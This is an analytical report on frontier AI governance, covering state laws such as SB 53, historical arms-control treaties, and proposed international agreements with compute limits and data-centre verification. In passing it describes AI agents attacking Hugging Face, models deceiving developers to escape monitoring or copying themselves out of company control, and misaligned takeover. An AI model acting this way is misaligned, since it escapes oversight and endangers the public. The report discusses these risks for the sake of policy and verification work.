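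The July incidents show another gap in SB 53. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could reasonably argue that the attack did not qualify. The law is therefore poorly suited to collecting reports of near misses, which were the most useful warnings available.

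Each law also protects a particular population or market. EU law binds an American developer that sells in Europe, but it cannot stop a developer that sells nothing there from training a dangerous model. Similarly, California law cannot stop a laboratory in China that does no business in the state. If a model could harm people worldwide, their safety depends on the rules of the country where its developer works.

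The lawmakers behind the three state laws have reason to defend them, but recognise that the laws are not enough. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. They asked developers to negotiate a joint framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was probably moving faster than governments could. They did not want the framework to replace state, federal or international action. Companies that agree to restrict their work may also need a government's approval to avoid breaking competition law.

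### Preparing for failure

Even good rules will sometimes fail to prevent an accident. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how different organisations should respond together when it fails. His argument is conceptual. He discusses the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and compares AI with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, but does not count how many policies contain a joint response plan.

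Mengesha considers cases that the policies do not clearly cover. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, or a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. The developer, the cloud provider, the laboratory and the government would each see part of the problem, and they might be discussing it with each other for the first time. Mengesha attributes the neglect to the fact that a company that slows down or keeps emergency staff ready bears the expense, while everyone benefits. He found one condition that takes account of other developers, but it was counterproductive because it let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without them.

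Mengesha's remedy is a "scenario response registry". A public authority would choose possible emergencies, and companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants could put up money they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know how close disaster was, even though they all wanted to cooperate. Knowing what others will do could make contributing less risky.

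The July incidents support Mengesha's diagnosis, since both OpenAI and AISI failed to act on earlier warnings. A registry could help with such cases, and a national authority could run one without a treaty. But he accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risk.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed the preparations of 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They led the study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and the contributors included Chinese AI companies and foreign researchers. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in testing AI, checking compliance and holding anyone accountable.

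Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed and what they may access. Qiao and colleagues also found clear gaps in emergency response, in learning from incidents, and in exchanging information and holding exercises across borders. They recommend comparable safety tests, joint checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and shared incident reports.

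The study measures arrangements on paper, and a country can have an AI safety office that achieves nothing. It also leaves out military AI. The 24 countries don't all matter equally, because a missing rule in a country with a frontier developer could affect everyone, while the same gap elsewhere mostly affects that country's ability to cope. The results support the claim that countries are unprepared more strongly than the claim that they need a treaty to prepare.

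### The case for acting nationally

A country could close many of these gaps without a treaty. It could regulate internal models, require reports of near misses and make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that the US government can hold back a leading developer.

National rules can also spread. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's standards, and using the same procedures everywhere is often cheaper than maintaining several versions. This is how EU privacy law came to influence companies around the world. In about two years, AI policy has spread from one company to its competitors and then into American and European law.

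Differences between laws can also be useful. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so regulators will be able to compare early reports with more complete ones. Regulators in Illinois will find out whether independent audits catch problems that companies miss. A treaty that adopted Anthropic's 2023 thresholds would have locked in a test that Anthropic itself found ambiguous within two and a half years. Amodei supports leaving room for experiments, and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

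But rules spread through markets only to developers that want to sell their products, and the rules that have spread so far mainly require developers to publish and report information. If a company keeps a model for its own research, a foreign regulator has little market access to withhold. Mengesha also warns that AI failures may become too severe and too fast for institutions to learn from them as they occur.

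National action is most promising if a few countries host all the developers that matter. A US law could remove much of the competitive pressure between American companies, but each wait of 60 to 90 days could shrink their lead over Chinese developers unless those developers waited too.

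## Lessons from earlier agreements on dangerous technology

No national law can make foreign developers wait, so slowing AI everywhere would require an agreement between rivals. Governments have tried to reach such agreements on other dangerous technologies, and the table compares four attempts. The times run from the first formal proposal or talks to the date the agreement took legal effect.

| Attempt | What it limited | How others could detect cheating | What members gained | Time taken | Result |
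|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All nuclear work with military uses | International ownership and inspection | Safety from an arms race, shared civilian uses | Six months of talks, no agreement | An arms race |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Inspectors check materials and sites | Civilian technology, neighbours without bombs | 12 years | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
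| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections, only complaints | A ban on weapons that few armies relied on | 7 years | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | A safer atmosphere, trade, and money for poorer states | 7 years | Nearly complete phase-out |

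### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if every country handed its most dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The idea came from a State Department report by experts who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wanted the authority to own the uranium and the reactors because they did not think inspections would be enough. They also wanted it to spread its plants among many countries so that no country would have a head start if the arrangement collapsed.

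Ownership would also have made cheating easier to recognise. In his speech presenting the American plan to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch argued that if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, a plant run by anyone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal" (reproduced in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the talks failed. One obstacle was inspection. Monitoring thorough enough to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb project would also have exposed Soviet military secrets to the Americans. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors on Soviet soil at all.

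The two sides also disagreed about sanctions. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN and refused to give up its veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worth little, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise.

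The order of steps was just as difficult to agree on. Under the American plan, a survey of the world's uranium would come early, while the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. It could therefore have learned about Soviet resources and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, consider how to ensure compliance only afterward.

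In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Many American officials expected the United States to keep its nuclear lead for years, and Stalin was determined to get his own bomb. In terms of the race models, inspections can reassure states that already prefer mutual restraint but cannot make other states prefer it.

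An AI agreement would face the same problem over which steps come first. The United States leads in chips and in the most capable models, so a freeze would preserve its advantage, and an early survey of data centres would reveal more about the side that had kept more secret. The position is easier than in 1946 in one respect, because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, while the Soviet Union had no bomb.

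The episode also shows how quickly a radical idea can become policy after a shock. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed giving up the most powerful weapon in the world, although much of the support for the idea was shallow and soon faded.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a more modest aim. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them but had to pursue disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology if they accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that these checks, known as safeguards, rest on accounts of nuclear material, which the IAEA backs up with seals, cameras and inspections.

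The accounting resembles a shop's stocktake:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should end the year with 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104 kg, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

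This calculation works because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once. Inspectors could also count AI chips for the same reason. But someone can steal a trained model by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft.

Even nuclear inspectors can account only for material they know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. Some of the secret work took place at the same complex as the inspected sites. The IAEA later obtained broader rights of access, but only in countries that agree to them.

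In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA reported this to the UN Security Council, which did not force North Korea to explain the discrepancy. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for several years, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would likewise need a credible response to cheating as well as a way to detect it.

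In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before it joined. The treaty probably helped, but it does not explain the whole difference. Bombs were expensive, the United States promised to defend allies that might otherwise have built them, and Kennedy's fear may have been exaggerated.

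Safeguards also became stronger over time. The first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Now 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Its members were still divided in November, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026).

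The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for stopping a race between the leading countries, because it left the United States and the Soviet Union free to keep building nuclear weapons. A similar agreement on AI might keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states, but it would do little to prevent a takeover by a misaligned system built in the United States or China.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

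The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

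Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not detect violations and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. A new attempt would also be hard. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes consensus as difficult to reach in today's politics, even on a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

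AI resembles biology in that the same equipment serves peaceful and dangerous purposes. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and a data centre can serve customers or train a prohibited model. The data centre should be easier to detect, because it is much larger and uses far more electricity. But biological weapons were easier for states to give up than AI would be, because armed forces want AI. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before a treaty banned such weapons, partly because it saw little military use for them.

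The ban had some value because it meant governments had to hide any biological weapons. But the Soviet case shows a serious risk for a red line on superintelligence, since one side could stop while the other continues in secret. In the race models, the side that stopped then gets the worst result.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs in about a decade. As evidence and substitutes improved, members tightened this to a nearly complete ban.

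The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid many of their costs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support limits and could expect to sell the replacements. Every UN member eventually joined. *Lessons for COP30* reports a 98% reduction in ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

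Cheating was also unusually easy to detect, because CFCs spread through the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model from the other side of the world. Advanced AI is also harder to replace than CFCs were. Refrigerators can keep food cold without CFCs, but a country that gives up a more capable AI system loses that capability. Less capable or more specialised systems might do most of what people want, and better alignment methods could reduce the loss further, but neither would satisfy a government that wants military superiority.

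Trade restrictions are easier to copy. A group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could sell them only to members, which would give other countries a reason to join. That incentive would be weaker for China, which is developing its own chips and is already subject to American export controls.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Many proposals for an international AI agency take the IAEA as their model. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that this is a mistake. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry, so limiting AI could mean giving up far more. Nuclear technology also depends on enriched uranium or plutonium, which states can keep from each other, and AI has no real equivalent to these materials. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms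 a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Their point about materials is partly a matter of degree. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China despite tight controls, and they think Chinese companies could eventually catch up in chip production.

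*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. One exception is a study by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if states focus on chips and prepare early. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative.

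Differences in ownership and timing make AI harder to compare with nuclear technology. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while the leading AI developers are private companies with customers and investors to satisfy. Nuclear diplomacy also began after the destruction of two cities had shown the danger. AI has caused no such disaster, and the break-ins of July 2026 killed nobody.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he accepts that the analogy is imperfect. He fears that China, which is behind in AI and feels vulnerable, could try to take control of Taiwan and its chip industry. He wants the United States and China to negotiate arms control and use their joint dominance to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's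 Mythos.

Ferguson observes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, but he thinks China needs such talks now because it is behind. The history he cites gives little reason to expect China to agree. The Soviet Union was even more vulnerable in 1946 than China is now, and it chose to build a bomb. There may also be too little time. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos in six to 18 months, while the three successful negotiations in the table took at least seven years, so negotiators would have to write rules that still made sense several model generations later.

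Much of this dispute depends on which AI systems an agreement would cover. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, considers nuclear-style governance suitable for AI that could cause broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Training a frontier model currently fits this description fairly well, but a model that anyone can download does not. For AI that is both accessible and very risky, Vermeer suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their case is therefore weaker for the systems that people who fear extinction most want to control than it is for ordinary AI.

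### How often treaties work

Four famous cases cannot show how often attempts to govern dangerous technology succeed. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked and the Baruch Plan because so much was at stake. Governments may also sign mainly those treaties they already expect to keep, which would make treaties look more effective than they are.

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. *Lessons for COP30* describes this review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties that exist.

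In Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, two members of the research team say that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only promising design choice for treaties outside trade and finance. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can accept them.

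This is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty based only on reporting would achieve much. It is weaker evidence against a treaty with penalties, although states that accept penalties may be the ones that already meant to comply. A lack of measurable effects can also reflect poor data, especially for a treaty meant to prevent something rare. The review also left out agreements between just two countries, including the arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedent for a US-China deal.

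## Proposed international agreements and how compliance could be checked

Most detailed proposals for an AI agreement start with the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The proposals range from banning a few uses of AI to stopping the manufacture of advanced chips.

### Calls for red lines and a ban

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away. According to Wikiwand's *Global call for AI red lines*, they also want an independent organisation to implement the agreement but leave the choice of red lines to governments. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gives two examples: AI should not impersonate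 a human being or copy itself.

Governments would have to check compliance with these two rules in different ways. Victims of impersonation can complain, but inspectors would have to test a model to find out whether it can copy itself, and even its developer may not discover that ability until training is over. Developers can also cross a red line by accident. OpenAI never intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a red line against such attacks would do little to prevent them unless it also required precautions.

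The Future of Life Institute followed in October 2025 with a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and when the public strongly supports it.

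A breakthrough in alignment might satisfy the first condition. The second would let the public refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, for example because it would leave people without work or influence. The ban could therefore appeal to supporters of either the alignment-first or the socio-technical view. But the one-sentence statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

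### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, sets out a ban of this kind article by article. It would limit the amount of computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

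States would have to prevent any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the run further trains an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit would rule out a run the size of the one used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models of any size.

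The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make training cheaper or improve AI chips. The rules cover teaching and publishing as well as laboratory work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would fail without these restrictions.

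An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each member would have a veto. Other countries could join but would have to accept amendments that the council made without their consent, and countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues answer the charge that this is unfair by arguing that the council reflects who leads in AI and could add members, and that joining would bring security and access to AI. These are better reasons for the two powers to like the arrangement than for India or Brazil to accept it. A larger council would be fairer, but each extra veto would slow decisions.

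The agreement would have no fixed end date. The council might lift the restrictions once alignment research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored development project. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready for this to take decades. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips.

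If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would have promised not to retaliate. Such an attack could start a war, because a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and a nuclear power inside it might break its promise. Scher and colleagues answer that the threat deters better when everyone knows about it, and that written limits, such as a ban on annexing territory, make abuse less likely. That may hold for smaller countries, but bombing American or Chinese data centres would be so dangerous that, between those two countries, the agreement would depend mainly on each wanting to keep it.

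### An agency, a laboratory and a compact

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) recounts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has supported an AI organisation similar to the IAEA. That earlier draft treaty would have set up a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. An inspection agency can only be as useful as the rule it checks. If the rule merely required companies to publish a safety policy, inspectors would confirm only that the policies existed.

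Some proposals would have states develop the most advanced AI together in a joint laboratory, such as the "Multinational AGI Consortium" proposed in 2023 and cited by Scher and colleagues. A shared project would end the race between its members, much as merging teams does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The members would have more time to work on alignment, but they might still fail. Whoever controlled the laboratory would also control the most powerful AI in the world.

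The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, launched in Geneva in July 2026, starts from what governments already agree on. The Strategic Foresight Group, the Mumbai think tank behind it, found the same four categories of extreme risk in policies and scientific warnings around the world, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists some of the evidence: China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the European Union and India have issued guidance.

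This is decent evidence that very different governments worry about the same things, but much weaker evidence about whether they would let each other's inspectors in, because each wrote its own rules for its own territory. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) mentions the landmine ban among the successes that participants at the launch hoped to learn from. The United States, China and Russia never joined that ban, and an AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out almost every frontier developer.

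### Ending the production of AI chips

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes that governments shut down the factories that make advanced AI chips, compensate the owners and buy back chips already in use. Countries would check each other's compliance. They might also have to monitor people who had worked in the industry to make sure nobody restarted it in secret. Krueger gives no date or condition for ending the arrangement.

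The plan is more feasible than it sounds because so few companies make these chips. TSMC, the dominant producer, relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, with optics from the German company Zeiss. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved lately. However, losing AI would already be a large loss.

In exchange, the world would get more warning of cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the chip industry from nothing. Under their own draft, the chips would still exist, and a country that broke the agreement could start training immediately. They still prefer to keep the chips because they think monitoring can work and want people to have the benefits of existing AI.

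Krueger also answers the fear of war. If governments do nothing until AI causes a disaster, he expects them to panic and perhaps bomb data centres. If the danger grows slowly while AI becomes cheaper to build, he expects them to drift into mass surveillance. He considers an orderly shutdown safer than either, but warns that it becomes less effective every year as chips and better models spread.

### Plan A

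In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, which describes a more permissive deal called Plan A. The group presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains how the deal would work.

Under one proposal, the United States and China would take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that both sides could audit. Companies would keep training AI there, under a limit on its abilities that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, keep the systems in secured data centres and use them for alignment research. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Around 2040, if the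 governments were very sure that their AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy.

MIRI's team wants an agreement that could last for decades. Plan A assumes that its agreement will eventually break down, as arms control often has, and aims to use the time before then. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

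The two plans also treat AI research in opposite ways, since Plan A would make it public. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that publication could help someone find a method so efficient that rules for large data centres no longer mattered. Another participant warned that if instead only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other being able to tell.

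*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a bigger objection, that the plan makes chips visible to both governments but gives them no procedure for deciding what to do next. Suppose American experts think it is safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese experts disagree. If both countries must consent, either can hold back progress for its own advantage, but if one can proceed alone, the race resumes.

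China might sign because it is behind in AI and the deal would guarantee it parity with the United States. Many Americans would object for the same reason. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a president cannot simply order private companies, Congress and the courts to go along.

### How far a compute limit reaches

On Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions, Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 useful operations per second in training. The time a group of these chips needs to reach the draft treaty's upper limit is 10^24 operations divided by their combined speed.

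| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Faster chips count for more, and Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a standard server with eight B200s would exceed the limit. That server would take about 21 months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

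Better algorithms weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 1/27 as much, or about 3.7 × 10^22. The 16 unmonitored H100s could then train it in 27 days instead of two years. To keep the original protection, governments would have to lower the limit by the same factor, and the unmonitored allowance would shrink from 16 chips to less than one.

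Cheaper chips let more people afford the operations a model needs, even though the number of operations stays the same. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, an invented but modest figure, then cheaper chips and better algorithms would together cut the price of the hardware for a two-year run from $500,000 to about $6,700 in three years. The estimate for algorithms also predates the AI agents that now do much of the work at companies such as OpenAI. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the 27-day run would be possible after only 17 months.

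Some critics complain that chip controls would create a surveillance state. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, admits that it would be a loss if nobody could own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. But nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also rejects the comparison with a dystopia.

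They are right about today's chips. But if algorithms keep improving, maintaining the same level of protection would eventually require monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. To prevent this, they would restrict research, though doing so would limit free expression. Plan A would use milder means to slow the improvement of algorithms and try to finish its work before the limit stopped being useful.

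Another weakness of the draft has grown since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote it when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained it. Agents already do so much of OpenAI's work that an agreement signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

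### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips were. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, so inspectors at a small number of factories could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to China's growing chip industry. Governments already restrict exports of chips and chip-making machines, but they have no shared register of chips.

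Governments could find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, satellite images and electricity data. A hundred thousand H100s use about 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires large power lines that satellites can see, but sixteen use only about as much power as four electric kettles. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate groups of 10,000 chips, are unsure about groups of 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In their timetable, monitoring of the largest sites begins on the first day, but registering the smallest groups takes two years. Their proposed treaty nevertheless requires a complete register within 120 days, which looks unrealistic given that timetable.

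The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. It supports a US bill that would require chips to verify their location, and says the technology to do this is proven. Scher and colleagues think chip-tracking software would help against private smugglers, but a determined government could defeat it.

Any search would miss some chips, so the agreement has to work even if a government runs a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of chips. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a cheating government to pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two hours. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the government would need more than a decade to build superintelligence. That estimate is a judgement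 about future technology, and a stolen or newly discovered algorithm could make the actual time much shorter.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count the chips at a registered site, seal the equipment and install cameras. Nuclear inspectors have long used similar methods, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI inspectorate would need trained staff, secure equipment and rules to protect commercial and military secrets.

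Suspicious undeclared sites are harder to check. The draft treaty would require a country to open such a site within 24 hours of a decision by the executive council, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory, which are the ones that matter most. The Soviet Union's insistence on its veto helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

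### Checking what the chips compute

A visitor who sees 10,000 chips in a building cannot tell whether they are running a finished model for customers or training a forbidden one. Chips exchange far more data during training, so one option is a device that limits this exchange, which would let a data centre serve customers while making large-scale training impractical. In 2026, experiments described in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirmed on real AI chips that such limits separate the two activities. Amodo, a hardware developer, has built a prototype of the device. Engineers might find a way to train with less data exchange, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on spreading training across many sites.

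MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a more thorough method. A tap on the network cables copies what the chips send each other, and a small secure device makes a digital fingerprint of each record so that nobody can alter it later. Inspectors choose records at random, repeat the calculations on isolated computers and compare the results. They would not have to repeat every calculation, because if 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

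Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have built prototypes of the taps, but nobody has run a complete system across rival countries' data centres. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* doubts that such a system would be practical. Many AI calculations give slightly different results each time, and forcing them to match exactly would slow down honest work as well as cheating. Companies would then have a reason to keep serious work off monitored chips. Accepting approximate matches would make the system faster but would also make cheating easier to hide.

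A cruder check might be cheaper but would reveal less. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing only the total amount of training, or the share of computing used for training, would not be enough to stop secret development. This limitation matters more now that a company can advance AI by running research agents, which looks much like ordinary use from outside.

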